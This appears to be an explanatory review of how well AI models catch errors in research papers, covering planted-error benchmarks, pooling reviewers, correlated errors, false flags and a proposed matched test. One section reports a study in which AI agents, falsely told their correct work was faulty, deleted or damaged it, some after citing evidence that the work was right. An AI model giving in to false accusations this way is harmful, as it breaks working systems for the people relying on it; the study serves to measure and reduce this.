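OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewer, splits a paper into passages of up to about 8,000 characters and checks them one at a time. The prompt for each passage also includes the five passages before it, the two after it, and a running summary of the definitions, equations, assumptions and claims so far. A separate call to the model then adds anything new to the summary. This lets the model detect a symbol that conflicts with a definition from several sections earlier without having the whole paper in one prompt.

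In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen and colleagues compared this procedure with a single prompt that asks for every problem in a paper. They used a model to insert 3,365 errors of four types into 74 papers from eight subject areas, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. Surface errors change a sign, index or number in an equation. False claims misstate a theorem, a definition or an empirical finding. Reasoning errors break a proof, for example by making it circular. Experimental errors include reversing cause and effect or reporting only the best of several runs.

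Six models, without extended reasoning, reviewed 24 of the papers both ways.

| Model | One pass | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

Every model caught more errors when it read passage by passage. For GPT-5.5, nearly all of the gain came from errors in the prose.

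| Type of error | GPT-5.5, one pass | GPT-5.5, passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Surface | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The figures for reasoning errors deserve little weight, because there were few such errors and the paper's introduction gives different rates (36.8% and 68.4%). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the running summary helps with prose errors, which often depend on distant passages, but not with errors that a reader can catch within one equation.

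The results for the four smaller models on all 74 papers don't fit this explanation well. The models caught 825 surface errors in one pass and 1,314 when they read passage by passage, an increase of 59%. The number of experimental errors they caught rose by almost the same proportion, from 725 to 1,148, and the number of false claims rose by 76%, from 949 to 1,672. If the summary were the main cause, detection of surface errors should have improved much less than detection of experimental errors.

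Longer lists of comments may explain much of the gain. On a separate set of poorly received conference papers, GPT-5.5 made about 7 comments per paper when it read in one pass and 22 when it read passage by passage. Each altered copy in the error test contained about 15 planted errors, so a reviewer that made seven comments could hardly have caught more than half of them. Reviewer3, a commercial system that makes about seven comments per paper, caught 26.5%. An experiment could separate the effect of reading procedure from that of list length only if both procedures returned the same number of comments. The summary may still help with some errors because, as Tu and colleagues point out, some inconsistencies show up only when a reader compares distant parts of a paper.

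Reading passage by passage also costs more. For one set of reviews by the two strongest models, Nguyen and colleagues paid about $177, compared with $27 for single prompts. The procedure also doesn't help in every field. In the mathematics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 79.3% of the errors in one pass but only 62.1% passage by passage, though this result comes from only three papers.

### False claims that the paper refutes

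GPT-5.5 scored 83.3% on false claims, but most of these claims conflict with something else in the paper, so the score may not show that it is good at catching plausible falsehoods. The model that planted the errors had to explain how a careful reader could detect each one from the paper alone. A second model then looked for passages that contradicted each edit, and kept the edit only if it found one or if the new text was an obvious methodological flaw by itself.

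One kind of false claim drops a condition from a theorem. For example, a continuous function on a compact set (such as the interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints) is bounded. Without "on a compact set", the statement is false, because f(x) = x is continuous on the whole number line and grows without limit. An altered theorem stayed in the test if it no longer supported a use of the theorem elsewhere in the paper. Another kind of false claim reverses a standard fact, for instance by saying that a higher prediction error means a better model. Anyone who knows the field could reject that without reading the rest of the paper.

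The test included some claims that the paper doesn't refute. When one of the researchers audited ten of the false claims, only seven were clearly valid errors. The doubtful cases across the whole audit included empirical claims that no passage contradicted. These are the closest thing in the test to plausible falsehoods, and the researchers treated them as defects in the benchmark. The 83.3% is therefore mainly a detection rate for errors that can be caught using evidence inside the paper.

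### Errors that every system missed

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, choosing from 62 kinds of error that covered statistics, measurement, causal inference and how far the results generalise. In the final, harder version of the test, which included deletions, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30.

| System | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
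|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The general models together caught 91 errors, and adding the two commercial reviewers, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the benefit came from combining different systems. Refine.ink added more to the best single model than any other system did, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

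All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

A reviewer that checks a paper passage by passage may find nothing wrong with what remains after a deletion, so it needs some idea of what a complete paper should contain. Even comparing the original with the shortened version may be hard for models. Litvak points to AbsenceBench, a test in which models were given both versions and did badly at identifying the deleted text.

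The systems caught some deletions, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so their detection rate is unknown. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the scoring, so a few of the seven may be weak test items, such as a deleted detail that a reasonable reviewer wouldn't ask for.

### How much pooling should add

If several reviewers miss errors independently of each other, the chance that they all miss the same one is the product of their miss rates. With detection rates d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, the pooled detection rate would be:

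1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)

For the six models that read passage by passage, this gives 1 − 0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670, or about 99%. But Nguyen and colleagues found that the six models together caught 83.3%. That is 11.7 points more than GPT-5.5 caught alone, though they missed about one error in six, whereas the formula predicts fewer than one in a hundred.

The same formula predicts that Litvak's eleven systems would miss almost none of the 100 errors. Some of these systems are the same model with different settings, so there is no reason to expect them to be independent.

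The gap would appear even if some errors were just too hard for any of the models, so it doesn't show that they miss the same errors because they learned from similar data. Suppose six reviewers examine 100 errors, of which 80 are ordinary and 20 are impossible to catch. Each reviewer catches 70% of the ordinary errors, independently of the others, for an overall detection rate of 56%. The formula predicts a pooled rate of 99.3%, since 0.44⁶ is about 0.007, but the actual pooled rate is just under 80%.

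Invalid planted errors can have the same effect. In the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, 33 of 40 planted errors (82.5%) were clearly valid, close to the pooled detection rate of 83.3%, so the six models together could conceivably have caught nearly every real error. The audit is too small to establish this, because the Wilson interval for 33 out of 40 runs from 68% to 91%, and reviewers may also have got credit for comments on invalid edits. A person would need to check the errors that all six models missed before using the gap as evidence of shared blind spots.

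### Shared difficulty or shared training

There is some evidence that models that label or compare texts make overlapping errors for reasons other than difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and the majority label counted as correct.

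Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth as k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth nine votes if r is 0 and one vote if r is 1. Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes.

Kohli then tried to control for difficulty by grouping the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. If the models had made independent errors within each group, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Difficulty explained 6.8% of this shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. These figures probably understate the role of difficulty, since an item people agree on can still be hard for every model.

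Other studies also find that errors overlap, especially between similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, though it acknowledges that some questions may be harder than others. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Like Litvak's results, this supports pooling different models instead of repeating one, but even different models' errors were far from independent.

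These studies concern votes, not pooled lists of errors. A weak judge can make a majority vote worse, and Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. By contrast, adding a reviewer to a pool can't reduce the number of errors caught, but it can add false flags.

### What the extra comments cost

In Litvak's test, the systems that caught more errors usually made more comments. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught 19 more errors than Claude Opus 4.8 and made 285 more comments, or 15 for each additional catch. If an author needed five minutes to assess each comment, each additional catch would take 75 minutes. But GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 192 more comments than with high reasoning and caught five fewer errors. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, including duplicates.

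Litvak didn't measure how many of these comments were wrong, and neither did Nguyen and colleagues in their error test. In the Zubeldia experiment, 1% to 27% of the flags that single models raised on clean astrophysics papers were false, depending on the model and prompt.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. The raters judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 83.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 81.9% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The figure was 92.3% for the human reviewer they considered best on each paper and 79.1% for the one they considered worst. About 14% to 18% of the AI criticisms were wrong or unclear. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, so this share might be higher if they had to list everything they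 noticed.

Those reviewers made about four criticisms each. At these rates, pooling all three would give an author about 13 criticisms per paper, of which two would be wrong or unclear. AI criticisms that no human reviewer made were correct nearly as often as those with a human counterpart (81.8% compared with 84.4%).

Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between AI reviewers than between human ones. When they paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this difference arises because the human reviews were about twice as long, and longer lists have a smaller share of matching pairs even when the lists are identical. Two identical lists of four distinct points match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two identical lists of nine match in 9 of 81 (11%).

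Keeping only the comments that several reviewers make can reduce false objections. Suppose three independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching an error and a 10% chance of raising a particular false objection. Keeping every comment catches 87.5% of the errors and lets through 27% of the false objections. Keeping only those that at least two reviewers make cuts the false objections to about 3%, but also cuts detection to 50%, no better than a single reviewer. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, requiring agreement removes fewer false objections than it would with independent reviewers. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

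### What users objected to

Nguyen and colleagues also made OpenAIReview available online, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It produced 27,587 comments in 1,360 reviews, about 20 per review. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against.

A model then examined the 283 rejected comments and classified 109 as false positives, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable demands for detail, which together make up 71% of the total. Another 63 were correct points that the author seems to have dismissed. The users had given no reasons for rejecting the comments, so these classifications are the model's guesses. A person checked 26 of them and agreed with 23.

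The votes can't be used to estimate the share of comments that are false flags, because few comments received a vote and the people who vote may not be typical. The 109 false positives are 16% of the comments that received a vote but 0.4% of all comments. Kim and colleagues report that 57.6% of OpenAIReview's comments were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 95.5% for their own reviewer. They were comparing a rival tool with their own, so a gap this large needs an independent check.

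OpenAIReview also makes many comments on good papers. GPT-5.5 made about 16 comments per paper on those with many citations, awards or high review scores, compared with 22 on poorly received papers. Strong papers can contain real mistakes, but an author who receives 16 comments can't tell from the number alone whether the paper has a serious problem.

### When an agent acts on a false flag

A person who receives a false flag loses time checking it. An AI agent told to fix its work may change something that was correct. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied this with 365 tasks in which an agent with correct work in front of it was falsely told that the work had caused a problem.

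In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for a mismatch. The files contain the approved setting and the ticket that authorised it, but the agent can't tell whether the manager is right without access to the certificate provider's system, which it doesn't have. The right response is to keep the setting and ask the provider to check. If the agent deletes the setting, secure connections to the site fail. The researchers measured damage by replaying such events, in this case 60 connection attempts, on what the agent left behind.

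Across 14 models, the agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. The rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had found evidence supporting the work before they damaged it. In 11.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited that evidence and then damaged the work.

The accusations came from users, files and project instructions, not from AI reviewers, and the researchers wrote them to invite harmful changes. Review comments are often more specific, and an agent can check many of them. For example, if a reviewer wrongly claims that a relapse rate conflicts with a table, the agent can check the table. The experiment is more relevant to flags that depend on outside evidence the agent can't reach.

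Mao and colleagues told two of the models not to reverse verified work unless they could point to new, independently checkable evidence in the workspace. This rule reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. A program that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in without evidence reduced it to 10.8%.

The tests included no true accusations, so they don't show how often these safeguards would prevent a needed correction. The rule could be a particular problem for plausible falsehoods. If a reviewer correctly reports that the earlier trial found a relapse rate of 18%, not 24%, an agent following the rule would have to keep the 24% unless the reviewer also supplied that trial.

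## What planted-error tests leave unmeasured

Many experimenters leave out plausible falsehoods, some deliberately, because a planted error is easiest to prove false when another passage refutes it. Their detection rates therefore don't measure how often a reviewer catches plausible false claims.

### Why test designers exclude plausible falsehoods

The rules of *SciReview*, a benchmark described in two abstracts for the ICML 2026 conference, explicitly exclude bare lookup errors, unsupported assertions and altered definitions that leave the text internally consistent. Experts write research texts in science, engineering, technology and mathematics. A specialist then inserts a few errors that look plausible in context but have serious consequences, and explains why each one is wrong.

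In the trial report, the wrong approval year in version (d) would be excluded as a bare lookup error. The 24% in version (c) would probably be excluded too, because only the earlier trial refutes it. The other *SciReview* abstract also excludes errors that break the text's internal coherence, which may rule out flat contradictions such as the 30% in version (a). The remaining errors would most resemble the 20.4% in version (b), which a reader can refute by dividing two numbers from the table.

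The designers wanted errors that a reviewer can find only by re-deriving a claim from the text, not by retrieving a fact. This restriction keeps doubtful entries, like some of those in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, out of the answer key. It also prevents a model that has memorised many approval years from scoring well without following any text's argument. Teo and colleagues make a similar case about search, since a reviewer can't look up a contradiction that someone invented for the test.

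These are good reasons if the aim is to measure reasoning, but a person who relies on a review doesn't care whether the model derived a correction or remembered it. A reviewer could get a perfect score on SciReview and miss every error of the kind it excludes. Such errors are common in real documents, as Baethge and Jergas found for medical quotations and Iwamoto and colleagues found for newspaper corrections.

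The test covered GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of them found all the errors in more than one text. GPT-5.4 had the highest average detection rate, 62%, when there was no penalty for false positives. When a single false positive disqualified the whole run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

*SciReview* suggests that high detection without a penalty for false positives can hide a reliance on surface patterns. GPT-5.4's fall from 62% to 10% under the penalty is weak evidence of that, because a single false positive reduces a run's score to zero. If false positives were unrelated to the number of errors a run caught, the fall would mean that 16% of runs had no false positives. A reviewer that makes ten comments per text, each with a 17% chance of being wrong, would also have no false positives about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰), although about five out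 of six of its comments would be right.

### Errors that the authors admitted

Testing reviewers on errors that occurred naturally in papers avoids the question of whether planted errors resemble real ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that led to a published correction or a retraction. The papers came from withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. SPOT includes only papers from 2024 onwards and only errors that the original authors had acknowledged.

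SPOT also excludes errors that a reader could detect only with outside material, such as an image reused from another paper, so it has the same gap as SciReview even though nobody planted its errors. Of SPOT's 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated images, 18 are mismatched values, and the other nine concern statistics, materials or experimental set-up.

Ten models received each paper's text and images and listed every error they could find. An error counted as caught only if the model gave the right location and GPT-4.1 judged that the model's description referred to the same error. The table gives averages over eight runs. The last column is estimated by drawing sets of four runs from those eight.

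| Model | Detection rate | Flags that matched a known error | Caught at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.8% | 3.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 1.9% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.9% | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.6% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
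| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Detection varied widely by type of error, which the overall rates don't show. Within four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors and none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images. On average, o3 found 34.6% of the 48 errors that a reader can detect from the text alone.

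The 6.1% precision is harder to interpret, because Son and colleagues treated every flag outside their list as false. Most of the papers have only one listed error, but published papers often contain several mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker raised 316 flags on 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them (83.2%) as mistakes, though they considered only 86 substantive. If those flags had been scored against a list with one error per paper, at most 60 could have matched, and the checker's precision would have been no higher than 19%.

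Son and colleagues argue that genuine unlisted errors are rare in their results. Experts examined the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on two papers and found one such error, a wrong unit. Two papers out of 83 is a small sample, but the same case studies also include clear mistakes by the models. In a materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M that the researchers used. These figures don't conflict, because the optimal range is for the final mixture and 0.2 M is the concentration before mixing. Looking for conflicting numbers can evidently produce false flags as well as catches.

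### Later results on natural errors

Newer models do much better on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 29 equation and proof errors from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), built on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper into segments by theme, has agents check each segment, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the agents' reports. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about maps between mathematical spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample.

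With only 29 errors, the Wilson intervals are wide, from 38% to 72% for the single call and from 74% to 96% for PAT. Jayaram and colleagues list SPOT's original 21.1% beside their results but warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, because their grader accepts any logically equivalent description of the error. SPOT's figure also covers all 91 errors, including the image errors that o3 missed, so the difference overstates how much models have improved.

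PAT's last step uses Google search to catch invented papers and theorems, and that search could in principle turn up a paper's public withdrawal notice. Teo and colleagues switched off their system's literature search for this reason when they tested it on withdrawn papers.

The SPOT results for PAT don't include the share of its flags that were false, but surveys of authors who used an earlier version of the tool give some idea of its accuracy. At ICML, 35.4% of 733 respondents said that PAT had found a substantial gap in their theory, but 64.8% considered its feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact. At STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, the figures were 11.6% and 55.8% of 124 respondents. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer.

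*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests a newer model on natural errors that are closer to plausible falsehoods. The task was to check whether numbers in papers written by AI agents could be traced to the results they were supposed to report. An untraceable number can look ordinary because it is real but belongs to a different result. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of 53 claims that people had labelled untraceable (36%), and all 19 had a wrong source. A strict rule-based checker accepted seven of the 53, but it could certify only 23% of all the real claims. The model saw only the entries that the checker's search had ranked highest, so some of its mistakes may have come from missing evidence.

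### Why natural errors aren't a perfect standard

Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, because their authors, and often referees, have already missed them. Teo and colleagues tested four systems on withdrawn papers from a dataset that Zhang and Abernethy (2025) built for *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*. Their own system did much worse on these papers than on planted contradictions, and the other three matched the reason for withdrawal in only 5% to 18% of cases, even under the more lenient matching rule. But the withdrawn papers also differed from those with planted contradictions in field and type of error.

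A collection of natural errors includes only those that somebody eventually caught, so it leaves out any false claim that every reader believes. Requiring authors to admit the error narrows the selection further. Tu and colleagues note that large collections of papers with author-acknowledged mistakes are scarce, which is one reason experimenters plant errors.

Planted-error tests also miss the effect of training data. No model has learned a newly planted falsehood as fact, but a real error may have spread into training data before anyone corrected it. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that FineWeb-2, a public training dataset, still contains at least 124 errors from EU laws that have since been corrected. Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious corrected errors, without giving them any documents. When the models committed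 to one version, they chose the wrong one 45% of the time. A reviewer that has learned the wrong version may pass the error or even object to the correction.

### A test that would isolate plausibility

In most existing tests, plausible and implausible errors are different claims in different places. Zubeldia and colleagues used different edits for different severity grades, and Parekh and colleagues compared absurd phrases with reversed claims. To measure the effect of plausibility, an experimenter would have to replace the same claim in the same document with either a believable or an unbelievable error, and separately vary whether the document contains the evidence against that error.

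One of the documents could be the trial report. Its table of earlier research would either include the earlier trial's 18% relapse rate or have some other detail in its place.

| Relapse rate in the text | Table gives 18% | Table doesn't give the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (true) | Clean copy | Clean copy |
| 24% (false, plausible) | The report refutes it | Only outside evidence refutes it |
| 96% (false, implausible) | The report refutes it | Only outside evidence refutes it |

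Each reviewer would see one version at a time and would review all six both with and without web search. The earlier trial should be available online, but the original report should not, or the reviewer could find the error by comparing it with the version under review. The experimenter would also have to record whether the reviewer opened the earlier trial, because in the astrophysics test Claude Code could have downloaded cited papers but never did.

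The clean copies guard against reviewers that object to everything. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), all six models criticised 100% of the valid statistical claims. If any criticism counted as a catch, they would have scored perfectly on false claims too. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B found "clear errors" in almost all published articles from eight journals. Many of those articles may well contain errors, but a reviewer that gives nearly all of them the same verdict can't help anyone tell which ones do. In the matched test, a reviewer should therefore be credited with a catch only if it identifies the false relapse rate, and the experimenter should count how often it objects to the true one.

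People would also have to confirm that 24% is believable and 96% is not. *Tampered ML* (2026) uses a procedure that could be adapted for this. Human validators see an original experiment design beside one with a planted flaw and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is valid. In the matched test, people could compare the true and false versions without the table of earlier research. If they picked the true version about half the time, the falsehood would be convincing. Using the tested models as raters would be circular, since an error would count as plausible because the models had missed it.

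The 96% is also further from 18% than the 24% is, so it might be easier to notice even when a reviewer compares it with the table. The set should include names, dates and methods as well as numbers, so that the result doesn't depend only on numerical distance.

Suppose a reviewer without search catches 90% of implausible errors and 85% of plausible ones when the document refutes them, but 80% and 20% when it doesn't. Plausibility would then lower the catch rate by 5 points in the first case and 60 in the second, so the reviewer could catch plausible errors if it had the evidence. If search raised the 20% to 75%, better access to sources would be the obvious remedy. If the reviewer instead caught only 30% of the plausible errors that the document refuted, it would be failing to check plausible claims even when it had the evidence, and search would probably help less.

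### How many plants the test needs

Suppose a reviewer truly catches 80% of implausible errors and 60% of plausible ones. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With detection rates p and q, and m as their average, the number of plants needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

Here m is 0.7. The two terms in the brackets are 1.27 and 0.53, which add up to 1.80. Squaring that gives about 3.25, and dividing by 0.2² gives 81.2, so the test needs 82 plants in each group. With 12 in each group, as in Parekh and colleagues' comparison, the chance of detecting such a difference would be less than one in five.

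The formula assumes that the two groups are independent. The matched design uses the same documents in both groups, which can reduce the number needed. If a reviewer caught 22% of the errors only in their implausible version and 2% only in their plausible version, 45 documents would be enough. Showing that plausibility matters more when the evidence is outside the document requires a larger sample. For example, if the detection rate were 60% for plausible errors with outside evidence and 80% in the other three groups, the experimenter would need about 140 planted errors per group without matching.

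Testing 82 documents in six versions each, with and without search, would take 984 reviews per model. Zubeldia and colleagues paid about $0.55 for a single-model review with the long prompt. At that price, the reviews would cost about $540 per model, plus the cost of searching. Paying people to write and check the errors would probably cost far more.

### Studies that come close

No published study appears to run this full comparison. The medical test by Pandit and colleagues varied both how hard the false answers were to detect and whether the models had access to the research. But it used different answers at each level of difficulty, and the models judged single answers rather than whole documents.

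*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) grades errors by how close they are to a correct legal citation. Models caught nearly all citations of the wrong case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 36.5% to 60.6% of errors in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in legal briefs. The models often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the same topic. With prompts that tied the judgment more firmly to the cited page, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. These results suggest that errors are harder to catch when they are close to the correct citation, though checking the page also requires closer reading than checking the case.

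Gracia held the claim constant and varied the evidence. When models saw the wrong and corrected versions of a legal text side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. When each version was dated and the correction was labelled, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The label almost states the answer, so this measures whether models use explicit evidence, not whether they would look for it. All the errors were real ones from official texts, with no implausible versions for comparison.

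Experimenters can produce claims with a chosen level of plausibility. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) contains 540 fabricated claims at four levels of plausibility, with 129 to 143 at each. The researchers used them to study how false beliefs spread between AI agents, not to test reviewers, and did not design them as matched versions of the same statement.

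### Which models have faced planted falsehoods

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear to be the newest models from their companies to have been tested as reviewers of research papers with planted errors. Opus 4.8 was included only in Litvak's psychology test, and Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The main evidence on planted misstatements of cited sources comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 on 90 such errors.

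Evidence on later models comes from other tasks. Claude Opus 5 has reviewed code with real bugs and written rulings in court cases with planted false facts. Claude Opus 5.5 has reviewed faulty Django patches and misattributed numbers in AI-written papers. Neither these models nor the latest flagship models from OpenAI and Google seem to have reviewed research papers with planted falsehoods.
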